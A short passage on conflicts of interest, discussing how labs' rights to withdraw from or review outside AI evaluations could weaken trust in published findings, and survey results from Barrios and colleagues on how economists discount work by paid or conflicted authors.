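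*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses placing outside evaluators inside labs, which should narrow the gap in knowledge. But it suggests that contracts could let a developer withdraw before the findings appear. If labs used that right to keep unfavorable findings from being published, a missing report would be a warning sign. A published finding that a system is safe would also be less informative if a lab could drop one evaluator and try another. In the Barrios survey, a company's right to review a paper before release reduced trust the most, by 52%. Trust rose by 12% when the company had waived that right.

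Other specialists can help a reader judge an insider's argument, but they may be too forgiving of its author. Barrios and colleagues told economists that a paper defending supermarket mergers was written by someone who had earned $400,000 as an expert witness for a company in a similar case. Trust fell by 39% among financial economists but by only 23% among specialists in competition between firms, the field that supplies such witnesses. For the paid article on trading strategies, the financial economists were more lenient. Specialists may be lenient because they know that their colleagues' work is sound, but Barrios and colleagues think they are reluctant to admit a bias they might share.
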